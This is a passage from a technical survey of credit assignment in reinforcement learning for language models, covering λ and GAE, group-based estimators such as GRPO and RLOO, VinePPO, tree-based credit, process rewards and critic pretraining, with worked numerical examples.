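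In *Truncating Temporal Differences* (1995), Cichosz swapped the order of two summations to prove that traces and the forward-looking sum always agree in total. He began with the case in which no state occurs twice, which he noted is impossible when the number of states is finite. Within a single response, however, no state recurs, because each prefix is longer than the one before. The trace of a prefix is therefore just λ raised to the number of tokens since. Cichosz also found that the two versions differ slightly when the predictions change while the sequence is still running. The training program avoids this difference by holding the critic fixed while it computes credit.

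Since the program has the complete response, it doesn't need traces. It can start at the last token and work backwards:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \hat A_{t+1}.$$

In the example, this gives −0.3 for token 4, then 0.1 − 0.95 × 0.3 = −0.185 for token 3, and so on. Lambert implements the pass as a short loop in *Lecture 4* of his course on training language models. Adding the critic's old prediction to the advantage gives a new target for training the critic. For the first prefix, the target would be 0.5 − 0.44 = 0.06. Sutton suggested in 1988 that working backwards should give the best predictions when the data are already recorded.

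### Exact predictions

If the critic were perfect, λ = 0 would be the best choice, because each token's TD error would equal its advantage. This equality holds because each token leads to exactly one new prefix. Schulman and colleagues show that when the next state is partly random, as with a robot, the TD error equals the advantage only on average.

If the four predictions in the example were exact, token 2 would be the main mistake, since it cut the probability of success from 0.7 to 0.2. Real responses contain drops just as sharp. Wang and colleagues estimated values by sampling many continuations from points within a response. In one solution, the probability of success fell by 0.992 when the model wrote that x = 0 was the only solution. In another, it rose by 0.430 over a correct counting step. With exact values, a single response would be enough to assign credit correctly.

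Larger values of λ would still give the correct advantage on average, but with more noise. After token 1, the response succeeds with probability 0.7. At λ = 1, the token therefore receives 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 in 70% of continuations and −0.5 in the other 30%. The average is +0.2, the true advantage, but no single response gives that figure. Schulman and colleagues explain this by treating each TD error as an immediate reward for improving the prediction. With exact values, a token's own TD error contains its whole effect. Later errors average zero, so including them only adds noise.

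### Inexact predictions

Errors in the critic can bias the gradient when λ is below 1, but not when λ = 1. At λ = 1 the credit is the final reward minus $V(s_t)$, so the critic supplies only a baseline, and even a poor baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. When λ is below 1, the credit also includes predictions that the critic makes after the token. The errors in these predictions can differ depending on which token was chosen, and then they don't cancel in the expected gradient.

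Suppose the policy chooses between tokens X and Y with equal probability, and 70% of responses succeed after X but 30% after Y. The critic correctly predicts 0.5 before the choice, but predicts 0.4 after X and 0.6 after Y. With λ = 0, X receives an advantage of −0.1 and Y receives +0.1. Training therefore moves the policy towards Y, the worse token, and more samples would not correct this error.

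With λ = 1, X receives +0.2 on average and Y receives −0.2. If the critic is also badly wrong before the choice and predicts 0.9, the averages become −0.2 for X and −0.6 for Y. Although both are now negative, the policy still moves towards X at the same average rate. The probabilities of X and Y must add up to 1, so only the difference between the credits matters, and it is still 0.4.

The effect of setting λ = 0.95 depends on how many tokens follow X. If 100 more tokens follow and the critic keeps predicting 0.4, the estimate based on the final reward has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. X then receives about −0.098 on average, which has the wrong sign and is almost the same as at λ = 0.

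Schulman and colleagues regard bias as more harmful than noise because an algorithm with a biased gradient can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data, while averaging over more responses reduces noise. But the guarantee for λ = 1 holds only if the program computes the credits before it trains the critic on the same responses. A critic that had memorized their outcomes would predict every reward exactly, so all the credits would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

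In *TPPO*, Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary critic's predicted change between two points in a response had the right sign only about half the time. They describe the consequence as credit in the wrong order, which is accurate for any single response. At λ = 1, however, such errors add noise to the gradient without biasing its expected value. They would generally bias it at a lower λ.

In their robot experiments, Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results with λ between 0.9 and 0.99, while λ = 0 introduced too much bias. Lambert gives 0.95 as the typical value when training language models from human feedback. That value comes from a different kind of problem, and whether it suits long reasoning depends on how generating text differs from controlling a walking robot.

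### Tokens as evidence of success

When the reward is 0 or 1, the true value is the probability of success, and each new token updates it as evidence would. In the primes problem from the opening section, a quarter of the responses that continued from "The prime numbers less than 20 are" succeeded. The number 2 came next in all of the successful responses and in a third of the failed ones. A 2 is therefore evidence of success with a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds of success from 1:3 to 1:1 and the value from 0.25 to 0.5.

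In general, Bayes' rule gives the probability of success after token $a_t$ as

$$V(s_{t+1}) = \frac{V(s_t)\,\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, r=1)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The probability of failure has the same form, with $1 - V(s_t)$ in place of $V(s_t)$ and $r=0$ in place of $r=1$. Dividing the first by the second removes the denominator, and taking logarithms yields the identity that Wang and colleagues use:

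$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} = \log\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, r=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, r=0)}.$$

Each token thus adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio to the log-odds of success. If the predictions in the four-token example were exact, the ratios for the first three tokens would be 2.3, 0.11 and 1.7. Token 2 would be about nine times as common among the continuations that fail as among those that succeed. Token 4 has no finite log-ratio because it makes success impossible.

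The identity also implies that two tokens can be equally strong evidence of success but receive different amounts of credit. A token with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises a value of 0.5 to 0.67, for an advantage of +0.17. On a problem that the policy solves 2% of the time, a token with the same ratio raises the value only from 0.02 to 0.039, for an advantage of +0.02. The advantage is still the right quantity to use for raising the expected reward, because the second token adds fewer successes. But even with a perfect critic, good steps on very hard problems would receive little credit.

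Wang and colleagues built a critic that adds up one learned number per token and converts the total into a probability. They note that the identity holds for true values under a fixed policy, but that the learned numbers are not guaranteed to match the true likelihood ratios.

### Classical assumptions and text

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps the terms of classical reinforcement learning onto language models one by one. The terms carry over easily, but several conditions that made the classical methods work well don't hold for language models.

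| | Classical problems | Text with a verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | Often partly random | Fixed by the chosen token |
| Discount factor | Often below 1 | Normally 1 |
| Reward | Often at every step | Normally only at the end |
| Length | 2,000 steps at most in the GAE experiments | Up to tens of thousands of tokens |
| Recurring states | Common | Rare after the first few tokens |
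| Restarting from a state | Hard outside a simulator | Possible from any prefix |

The rule about the next state holds only while the model generates all the text. If it runs a command or searches the web, the next prefix includes text that the policy didn't generate and that may differ between runs. The TD error after such a call reflects chance as well as the quality of the token.

Schulman and colleagues used a discount factor, $\gamma$, below 1 to reduce noise, and accepted that it biases the gradient even when the critic is accurate. Values between 0.99 and 0.995 worked best for their walking robot. At 0.99, a reward 1,000 tokens away would count for 0.004% of its size. A correct answer would also receive less credit just because its reasoning was longer. Developers avoid both problems by setting $\gamma$ to 1. Yang and colleagues justify this choice on the grounds that responses have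 finite length. $\lambda$ is then the only parameter that limits how far back credit extends.

Some training setups give rewards before the response ends. Lambert's lecture describes the usual PPO setup for human feedback, in which the reward at every token includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. The value of a prefix is then the expected final reward minus the expected future penalties, so it is no longer a probability of success and the log-odds identity no longer applies. GRPO puts the penalty in the training loss instead, which keeps it out of the advantages.

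#### Long responses

Response length matters most when λ is below 1, because the final reward enters a token's credit with a weight of λ raised to the number of tokens that follow. At λ = 0.95, the weight is 0.0059 with 100 tokens still to come and about 5 × 10⁻²³ with 1,000. In their experiments, Wei and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens per response in mathematics and up to 65,536 tokens for agents working at a computer terminal.

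An early token's credit therefore depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens. About 64% of the weight is on predictions over the next 20 tokens, and 95% is on those over the next 60. A mistake that surfaces 1,000 tokens later can still lower the credit of the token that caused it, but only after the critic has learned to predict failure soon after that token. For the final reward to carry half the weight in the credit of a token 1,000 tokens earlier, λ would have to be about 0.9993. Some methods, described in a later section, therefore raise λ as responses get longer.

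Schulman and colleagues' robots also ran for up to 2,000 steps, but they received a reward at every step, for example for moving forward, so even a window of 20 steps contained real rewards. With an outcome reward, a 20-token window in the middle of a response contains only predictions. A value of λ that worked well for walking is therefore weak evidence of what will work for a long proof.

#### Prefixes that never recur

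Sutton's best argument for bootstrapping uses a board game as an example. A player reaches a new position, then a familiar one that has led to defeat in 90% of many earlier games, but happens to win this time. A method that learns from outcomes rates the new position as winning, while a TD method rates it as bad because the position that followed is bad. The TD rating is probably right, because it uses data from many games instead of one.

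In text, a new prefix can't lead to a familiar one, because every later prefix contains it. If the policy gives each token in a 100-token prefix a probability of 0.9, another response will repeat that prefix about once in 38,000 attempts.

Once two responses diverge, they can also never share a later prefix. Suppose a critic kept a separate table entry for each prefix. Its bootstrapped estimate for a prefix would be the average of the entries one token later, weighted by how often each token occurred. Once the table had converged, this would equal the average outcome of all the responses that passed through the prefix, which is the Monte Carlo estimate, so bootstrapping would offer no advantage.

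Any benefit therefore has to come from generalization. A neural critic may have learned from thousands of other problems that dropping a minus sign usually leads to failure, and it can apply this to a new prefix. If it generalizes badly, bootstrapping spreads its errors to earlier tokens. Sutton described a case in which the bad position always leads to victory when it follows the new position. A TD method may then do worse than one that learns from outcomes. A critic for text at least receives the whole history as input, but it can still give too much weight to superficial resemblances.

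The classical evidence for a low λ comes from problems with few states. In one of Sutton's experiments, the method had to predict, from each of five positions in a row, at which end a random walk would leave. λ = 1 gave the worst predictions. Each training set had only ten walks, but they crossed the same five positions repeatedly. His proof that TD(0) converges to the right predictions also assumes that each state has features independent of the others, so that the method can in effect set each prediction separately, which no critic can do for every possible prefix.

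Because of such results, Cichosz called it "rather unlikely" that anyone would want λ = 1 and $\gamma$ = 1 together. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all methods for language models, including GRPO, now use Monte Carlo credit, the kind that λ = 1 gives. This reversal makes sense if bootstrapping in text depends entirely on how well the critic generalizes. But it doesn't prove that bootstrapping fails in text, and Yang and colleagues list bootstrapping among the largely unexplored options. Wang and colleagues' critic led to higher accuracy than an ordinary one at λ = 1, 0.95 and 0, although they applied λ = 0 to segments of text rather than single tokens. This supports improving the critic whatever the value of λ, but it doesn't show which value is best.

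#### Prefixes that can restart

A program can save any prefix of a text and continue from it any number of times, which most classical reinforcement learning problems don't allow. Schulman and colleagues, for example, thought a real robot could plausibly learn to walk with their algorithm if there were a way to reset its state and keep it from damaging itself. With a language model, the share of continuations that succeed is an unbiased estimate of the prefix's value, so no critic is necessary.

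Wang and colleagues used this method to obtain the values against which they judged their critics. They chose nine points in each of about 5,100 responses and sampled 128 continuations from each point, roughly 5.9 million in all. For a true value of 0.5, an estimate from 128 continuations still has a standard error of 0.044. That is precise enough to detect the effect of the false claim about x = 0, but most single tokens probably change the value by much less.

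## Estimating credit by sampling more answers

The simplest prefix to restart from is the prompt itself. The share of correct answers then serves as the baseline, as in the primes example. Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO), GRPO and Dr. GRPO all work this way. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they give response $i$ the credit

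$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j, \qquad \hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad \hat A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = r_i - \bar r.$$

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied RLOO, an estimator from 2019, to language models trained on human feedback. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a correction to GRPO called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right".

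Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. In RLOO, the baseline is 1/7 for a correct response, because one of the other seven is correct, and 2/7 for a wrong response.

| Method | Each correct response | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 |

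The RLOO credits are 8/7 times the Dr. GRPO credits. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, proves that the ratio is $G/(G-1)$ for any group of $G$ answers, which explains the factor of 4/3 in the primes example. The GRPO credits are the Dr. GRPO credits divided by 0.433. That divisor varies from group to group, so GRPO changes how much each prompt counts.

All three methods give every token in a response the same credit. Ahmadian and colleagues defend this by arguing that the whole response can count as a single action, because only a complete response earns a reward. They also argue that noise is a smaller problem for a pretrained model than for a policy trained from scratch, because the pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each point. When they trained a dialogue model with a critic, the reward it reached fell steadily as they lowered λ from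 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. But the reward in those experiments came from a model of human preferences, so the results are only indirect evidence about long chains of reasoning with a checked answer.

### How much each prompt counts

Only a mixed group, with both correct and wrong responses, teaches the policy anything. For a policy that solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

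$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

If each response is correct with probability $p$, a group of eight contains both correct and incorrect responses 99% of the time at $p = 0.5$, but only 15% of the time at $p = 0.02$ or $p = 0.98$. A run can therefore use most of its samples on groups that contribute nothing to training because all their responses receive the same reward.

*DAPO* (2025), an open training system, filters out uniform groups by sampling prompts until it has a full batch of groups with at least one correct and one wrong response. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this discards most very hard and very easy prompts and biases training towards a narrow range of medium difficulty. This bias comes from the small, fixed group size rather than the filtering. The discarded groups would have added zero to the update, so removing them makes the average update larger without changing its direction.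 *Reinforce-Ada* therefore varies the number of responses by prompt. With 64 responses instead of eight, a prompt with a 2% success rate gives a mixed group 73% of the time.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also shifts weight between prompts. In a large group $\sigma$ is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the division turns the gradient of the success rate, $\nabla p$, into

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}.$$

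*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses this expression to describe what Liu and colleagues call GRPO's difficulty bias. In effect, GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the prompts rather than the average success rate. Improving a prompt's success rate from 2% to 12%, or from 88% to 98%, counts about 2.1 times as much as improving it from 45% to 55%.

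The division gives extra weight to the hardest problems, which a developer may well want, but it gives just as much extra weight to problems that the policy has almost mastered. An imperfect verifier's rewards are also least reliable on the hardest problems.

Switching from standard GRPO to Dr. GRPO may make little practical difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Standard GRPO reached an accuracy of 0.526, and two runs of Dr. GRPO reached 0.529 and 0.544. The gap between the two Dr. GRPO runs is about as large as the better run's lead over GRPO. Such a short experiment on a small model can't rule out a larger effect with longer training.

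### Longer wrong answers

GRPO as published also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. In a policy gradient, whatever multiplies a response's log-probability acts as the reward for producing it. In the group of eight, a wrong response therefore has an effective reward of −0.0058 if it is 100 tokens long and −0.00058 if it is 1,000, so longer wrong responses are penalized less. A correct response has an effective reward of +0.0173 at 100 tokens and +0.0017 at 1,000, so shorter correct responses are rewarded more.

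Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may explain part of why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout training, which many readers took as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. They found the same division by response length in several popular implementations of PPO, some of them older than GRPO, although PPO's published objective doesn't include it. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division does no harm.

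Dr. GRPO removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, this kept wrong responses from growing steadily longer without reducing accuracy, so the bias did lengthen wrong answers in their runs. It is unknown how much the bias contributed to longer answers in DeepSeek's runs, since longer reasoning can also raise the chance of a correct answer. *DAPO* instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token carries equal weight.

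### Rare correct solutions

Reinforcing the correct responses in a group can make other correct responses less likely. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, usually with algebra, and 5% of all its responses solve it with geometry. A group may well contain correct algebraic solutions, some failures and no geometric solution. The update then raises the probability of the algebraic solutions and, because probabilities add up to 1, may lower the probability of the geometric ones.

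Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this can happen. Let $\mu$ be the probability of a correct response and $\tau$ the probability of a rare correct type. The probability that a group of $N$ responses is mixed but doesn't include the rare type is

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu - \tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N.$$

The first term is the probability that no response is of the rare type. The other two subtract the groups in which all responses are correct or all are wrong, since those groups cause no update. For the geometric solution, the result is 45% with two responses, 66% with eight and 19% with 32. Very small groups often cause no update because their responses are all correct or all wrong, while large groups usually include the rare solution. The risk of an update from a group without the rare solution is therefore greatest at intermediate sizes, which are the most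 common in practice.

Plyusov and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with different group sizes. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct, and averaged it over six mathematics benchmarks. A model can score well at $k = 256$ even if it rarely produces correct solutions.

| Responses per prompt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
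| Before training | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |

Single-response accuracy rose with group size, whereas pass@256 fell to a minimum at eight responses per group and then partly recovered, much as expected from the formula. The match is only qualitative, because $\mu$ and $\tau$ differ between prompts and change during training. Losing alternative solutions to the same problem can't fully explain the fall in pass@k, because pass@k also fell during training in a maze experiment where every prompt had only one correct path.

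Their remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies the credits of a group by $(1 - \bar r)^\gamma$. Here $\gamma$ is a setting, usually 0.5, not the discount factor. With two correct responses out of eight, the multiplier is 0.87 and the credits shrink to +1.5 and −0.5. With seven correct responses, it is 0.35, so prompts the policy mostly solves have much less influence. At eight responses per prompt, F-GRPO raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3 and pass@1 from 37.3 to 38.6.

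Most of the gain in pass@256 seems to come from making smaller updates. Plyusov and colleagues also ran ordinary GRPO with a learning rate lowered to match F-GRPO's average reduction in credit. This run had a pass@256 of 69.2, which accounts for 5.1 of the 6.2 points gained. Its pass@1 was 37.8, so F-GRPO kept a modest advantage on both measures. Another method, differential smoothing, had a pass@256 of 73.8, higher than F-GRPO's, and a pass@1 of 37.7.

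### Restarting from the middle of a response

Restarting from later prefixes gives credit to parts of a response. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, divide a solution into reasoning steps and sample $K$ new continuations from each point between steps, with $K = 9$ as the default. The share of continuations that succeed is the estimated value $\hat V$ of that point. Each step receives the difference between the estimates after and before it, and every token in the step receives the same credit:

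$$\hat A = \hat V(s_{\text{after}}) - \hat V(s_{\text{before}}).$$

At the last step, the response's actual reward replaces the later estimate. The program uses the extra continuations only to estimate values and doesn't train the policy on them directly. The method changes only the source of the values in PPO's update.

The credit has the form of a TD error with λ = 0, but it lacks the bias that a critic can introduce. An average of sampled outcomes has no systematic error, so the expected gradient is correct for any $K$, even $K = 1$.

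The estimates are still noisy. Each continuation succeeds with probability $V$, so its reward has variance $V(1-V)$, and an average over $K$ independent continuations has variance

$$\frac{V(1-V)}{K}.$$

For $V = 0.5$ and $K = 9$, the standard error is 0.17, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.24. A step that raises the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.6 would receive negative credit about one time in four. The errors of neighbouring steps are also linked, because if the estimate between two steps is too high, the earlier step receives too much credit and the later one too little. The noise disappears where success or failure is already certain, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the estimates became more accurate towards the end of a solution.

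The VinePPO experiments used models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models and both datasets, and its lead was larger on MATH, the harder of the two. Its accuracy rose as $K$ increased from 1 to 3 to 9. VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at any given training accuracy, which suggests that finer credit led to less memorization. The settings were tuned for PPO and left unchanged for VinePPO, so tuning is unlikely to explain VinePPO's lead over PPO.

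Each VinePPO training step took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and up to twice as long for the large one. But VinePPO needed fewer steps, so its total time to reach PPO's best accuracy was shorter by a factor of 3.0 for the small model and 1.51 for the large one. It also needed no critic, which would have taken 112 GB of memory for the 7-billion-parameter model.

This extra computation grows quickly with the length of the response. A ten-step solution has nine points between steps, so sampling nine continuations from each produces 81 for a single training response. If these are on average half as long as the full solution, they contain about as much text as 40 full solutions. Doubling the solution's length, with steps of the same size, doubles both the number of continuations and their average length, so the amount of extra text grows about fourfold. The savings on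 GSM8K and MATH may therefore not carry over to responses of tens of thousands of tokens. Longer steps would require fewer continuations but make the credit coarser. The coarser credit might do little harm, since Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely changed the chance of success.

### Sharing prefixes in a tree

If several responses begin with the same text, each of their outcomes is also a sample from every prefix they share. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, use this to obtain finer credit from an ordinary group, with no extra sampling. Their method, TEMPO, arranges the responses in a tree that branches wherever two of them diverge. The value of a prefix is the average reward of all responses that pass through it, and the credit of token $t$ in response $i$ is

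$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{(r_i - \bar r) + \big(V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big)}{\sigma}.$$

The first bracket is the usual group credit. The second is zero except where the tree branches.

In the primes problem from the opening section, all four responses open with the same words, and then two continue with 2, one with 1 and one with 3. Suppose the two starting with 2 list the same numbers up to 17, and then one adds 19 and the other stops. The tree values are 0.25 before the first number, 0.5 after the 2 and 0 after the 1 or the 3. Without the division by $\sigma$, the 2 in the failed response receives −0.25 + 0.25 = 0, whereas GRPO would have penalized it. The decision to stop at 17, which was the actual mistake, receives −0.25 − 0.5 = −0.75.

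This example is unusually favourable because independent responses often diverge within a few words. For example, one may begin "We list" and another "Let us list". Once no other response shares a prefix, the estimated value of that prefix and every later one is the response's final reward. The token where the response diverged, however trivial, therefore receives the entire difference between that reward and the average for the last shared prefix, and later mistakes are not corrected individually.

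The formula also counts some credit twice. The group credit already equals the true advantage on average, as the opening section showed, so adding an accurate TD error gives a branching token about double its advantage. TEMPO is best understood as GRPO with extra weight on the tokens where responses diverge.

That extra weight may still be useful. Tran and colleagues compared TEMPO with GRPO by training two Qwen3 models. On MATH, TEMPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 82.4% to 87.0% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 87.6% to 91.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it raised accuracy by about 3 points for each model. Training took roughly as long as it did with GRPO. The comparison doesn't show whether the gains came from the value estimates or from the extra weight on branching tokens. A control that gave those tokens extra group credit, without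 using the tree's values, would separate the two effects.

Other methods create the branches deliberately. Tran and colleagues describe TreeRPO, which samples several continuations of each step and compares them with one another, and TreeRL, which branches at tokens where the policy is uncertain. TreePO saves computation by processing shared text only once. If eight responses share their first half, the policy generates the equivalent of 4.5 full responses instead of eight. However, all eight outcomes then follow from the same opening, so they provide no information about alternatives to it.

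### Eligibility traces without a critic

Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, try to bring the weighting of GAE to GRPO without training a critic. They start by rearranging the policy gradient. Writing $\nabla_t$ for the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$, with a discount factor of 1,

$$\sum_t \hat A_t^{\text{GAE}}\, \nabla_t = \sum_t \delta_t \sum_{l=0}^{t} \lambda^l\, \nabla_{t-l}.$$

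This is correct, for the same reason that traces and forward-looking sums agree, and the inner sum on the right is the eligibility trace. The next step is the problem. Without a critic there are no TD errors $\delta_t$ to insert, so Parthasarathi and colleagues replace every one of them with the response's group advantage $\hat A$. If $D$ tokens remain, counting the current one, and the limits on update size play no role, the token's credit becomes

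$$\hat A\,(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{D-1}) = \hat A\, \frac{1-\lambda^D}{1-\lambda}.$$

With λ = 0.99, which worked best, the last token of a 256-token response receives $\hat A$ and the first receives about 92 times as much. All tokens receive credit of the same sign, whatever they contributed.

GRPO-λ is a Monte Carlo method that weights tokens by their position. It is no longer a temporal-difference method, because it makes no predictions after the prompt and so has no changes in prediction to measure. Its substitutes for the TD errors add up to $D$ times the group advantage, not to the final reward minus the first prediction. The parameter λ also has a different meaning than in GAE. Setting it to 0 gives GRPO, which uses only observed outcomes, as GAE does at λ = 1. The appendix of *GRPO-λ* describes a higher λ as adding bias and reducing variance, the reverse of its effect in GAE.

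Parthasarathi and colleagues motivate the method by correctly noting that the group average is a biased estimate of the value of later prefixes, but even a poor baseline leaves the expected gradient correct. They also claim that the value of the prompt can exceed the value of a later prefix by at most the probability that a response has ended by that point. This bound holds only on average over prefixes. In the primes problem, the value drops from 0.25 to 0 when the policy writes 1, although no response has ended.

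Position weights might still help training, and the reported scores improved. Averaged over five benchmarks and several training datasets, accuracy rose from 33.4% to 34.6% and from 33.5% to 36.3% for two models with 1.5 billion parameters, from 14.2% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 42.9% to 45.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model's gain of 2.2 points is about half the 4.5 points reported in the abstract.

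The experiments don't show that the traces caused these gains. GRPO-λ also produced larger gradients than GRPO, and Parthasarathi and colleagues limited negative credit to −0.1 in GRPO-λ only. In the group of eight, the limit would raise the credit of each wrong response from −0.58 to −0.1. A variant with the opposite emphasis, which gave more weight to the loss on later tokens, performed about as well on average. The position of the credit therefore seems to matter little in these runs. Responses could have at most 256 tokens, or 768 for the largest model, so the experiments also provide little evidence about credit over long distances.

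### Rewards for individual steps

A *process reward model* is a network that scores each step of a response. Developers train it on steps that people have marked as right or wrong, as in PRM800K, or on the share of sampled continuations that succeed from each point. A model trained on success rates is in effect a critic for whichever policy wrote those continuations. A model trained on human labels instead scores the correctness of each step, and a step can be correct without making success more likely, as when it accurately restates the question.

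GRPO can use such scores by normalizing them across the group and assigning each one to the tokens in its step. Adding the raw scores to the final reward would be risky because the policy would learn to write more steps. If every correct step earned 0.9 and a correct answer earned 1, a response with ten correct steps and the right answer would earn 10, while one with twenty correct steps and a wrong answer would earn 18.

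Classical reinforcement learning has a solution to this, called potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can add rewards along the way without changing which policies are best, provided that each added reward is the change in some function of the state, called the potential. With $\Phi$ for the potential, no discounting, and $\Phi$ set to 0 once a response is finished, the total reward of a response with $T$ tokens is

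$$r + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = r - \Phi(s_1).$$

The intermediate terms cancel, as they did for successive predictions in the previous section, so twenty steps that make no progress earn no reward. Every response to a prompt loses the same amount, $\Phi(s_1)$, so the ranking of responses stays the same.

The same cancellation limits what shaping can do. The shaped rewards from token $t$ onwards add up to $r - \Phi(s_t)$, so if the program credits a token with that total, the potential acts only as a baseline. If the program instead totals the rewards for each response and subtracts the group average, as GRPO does, the shaping cancels completely.

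Shaping makes credit local only if the program credits each step with its own change in potential and not with later changes. This credit is the TD error with the process reward model as critic and λ = 0. The proof that shaping preserves the optimal policy then no longer applies, and a systematic error in the potential can favour the worse step. VinePPO avoids this because its estimates are correct on average, whereas a trained scorer's may not be. If a developer keeps the process reward model's last score instead of setting the final potential to 0, a wrong answer with a convincing final step earns extra reward, and the policy can learn to write such steps.

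*GRPO-VPS* (2026) measures progress without a separate scorer, by tracking how the model's own belief changes over a response. With models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, it produced higher accuracy and shorter solutions than a version that used a process reward model from Skywork. This supports rewarding progress, but a comparison with one external scorer can't show that trained scorers are worse in general.

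## Training a critic to predict success

Sampling continuations gives unbiased value estimates, but the compute required grows steeply with the length of the response. A trained critic takes less compute to use, because one pass over a finished response gives a prediction at every token, but those predictions are hard to make accurate. PPO with an ordinary critic at first did so badly on long reasoning that many developers turned to methods without a critic.

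### The critic's targets

A critic usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers replace its last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that outputs a single number. Once the policy has written a batch of responses and the verifier has marked them, the training program sets a target $T_t$ for each prefix. It then adjusts the critic's weights $\phi$ to reduce the average squared error:

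$$L(\phi) = \operatorname{mean}_t\,\big(V_\phi(s_t) - T_t\big)^2, \qquad T_t = V_{\text{old}}(s_t) + \hat A_t.$$

The critic's training target is its old prediction plus the GAE advantage. With λ = 1, this target equals the final reward, so every prefix of a wrong response has a target of 0, even those before the mistake.

The critic's expected squared error at a prefix $s$ has the derivative $2(V(s) - \mathbb{E}[r \mid s])$ with respect to its prediction $V(s)$, so the error is lowest when the prediction equals the average reward from that prefix, which is the true value. If 100 responses shared a prefix and 70 succeeded, the best prediction would be 0.7. The critic can therefore learn different values for the prefixes of a failed response, even though they all have the same training target. Long prefixes rarely recur, so the critic usually trains on only one outcome for each and has to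 generalize from similar text. The true values also shift whenever the policy changes.

### Why PPO first failed on long reasoning

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance investigated the failure by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. Under ordinary PPO, the model's responses became much shorter as soon as training began, and its accuracy on AIME fell. The answer checker gave no extra reward for short responses, so Yuan and colleagues looked at how PPO assigned credit and found that earlier tokens tended to receive higher advantages.

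They traced this to the critic's starting point. In RLHF, developers commonly start the critic from a reward model, since both networks read text and output one number. But a reward model is trained to score only complete responses. It gives unfinished text a low score that climbs as the response nears its end, so as a critic it predicts rising success at almost every token, whatever the token contributes. If the prediction rises by 0.001 per token, then at λ = 0.95 the TD errors add up to an advantage of about 0.02 for a token far from the end and much less for the last few tokens.

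This explains the pattern in the advantages better than it explains the short responses. A bias that depends only on position is nearly the same for every token the policy could have chosen at that point, so it should barely affect the choice. A more likely explanation for the short responses is that the reward model gives higher scores to text that looks finished. A token that leads quickly to an answer then raises the prediction more than one that begins another check, and PPO reinforces it. Either way, the collapse stopped when Yuan and colleagues changed the starting point, which is good evidence that the original starting point was responsible.

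Their remedy, *value pretraining*, trains the critic before policy training starts, using the final rewards of responses from a fixed policy. The critic's error fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens matter. After 100 steps of training, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suggest that the critic overfitted during the longest pretraining, though chance differences between runs could produce the same pattern.

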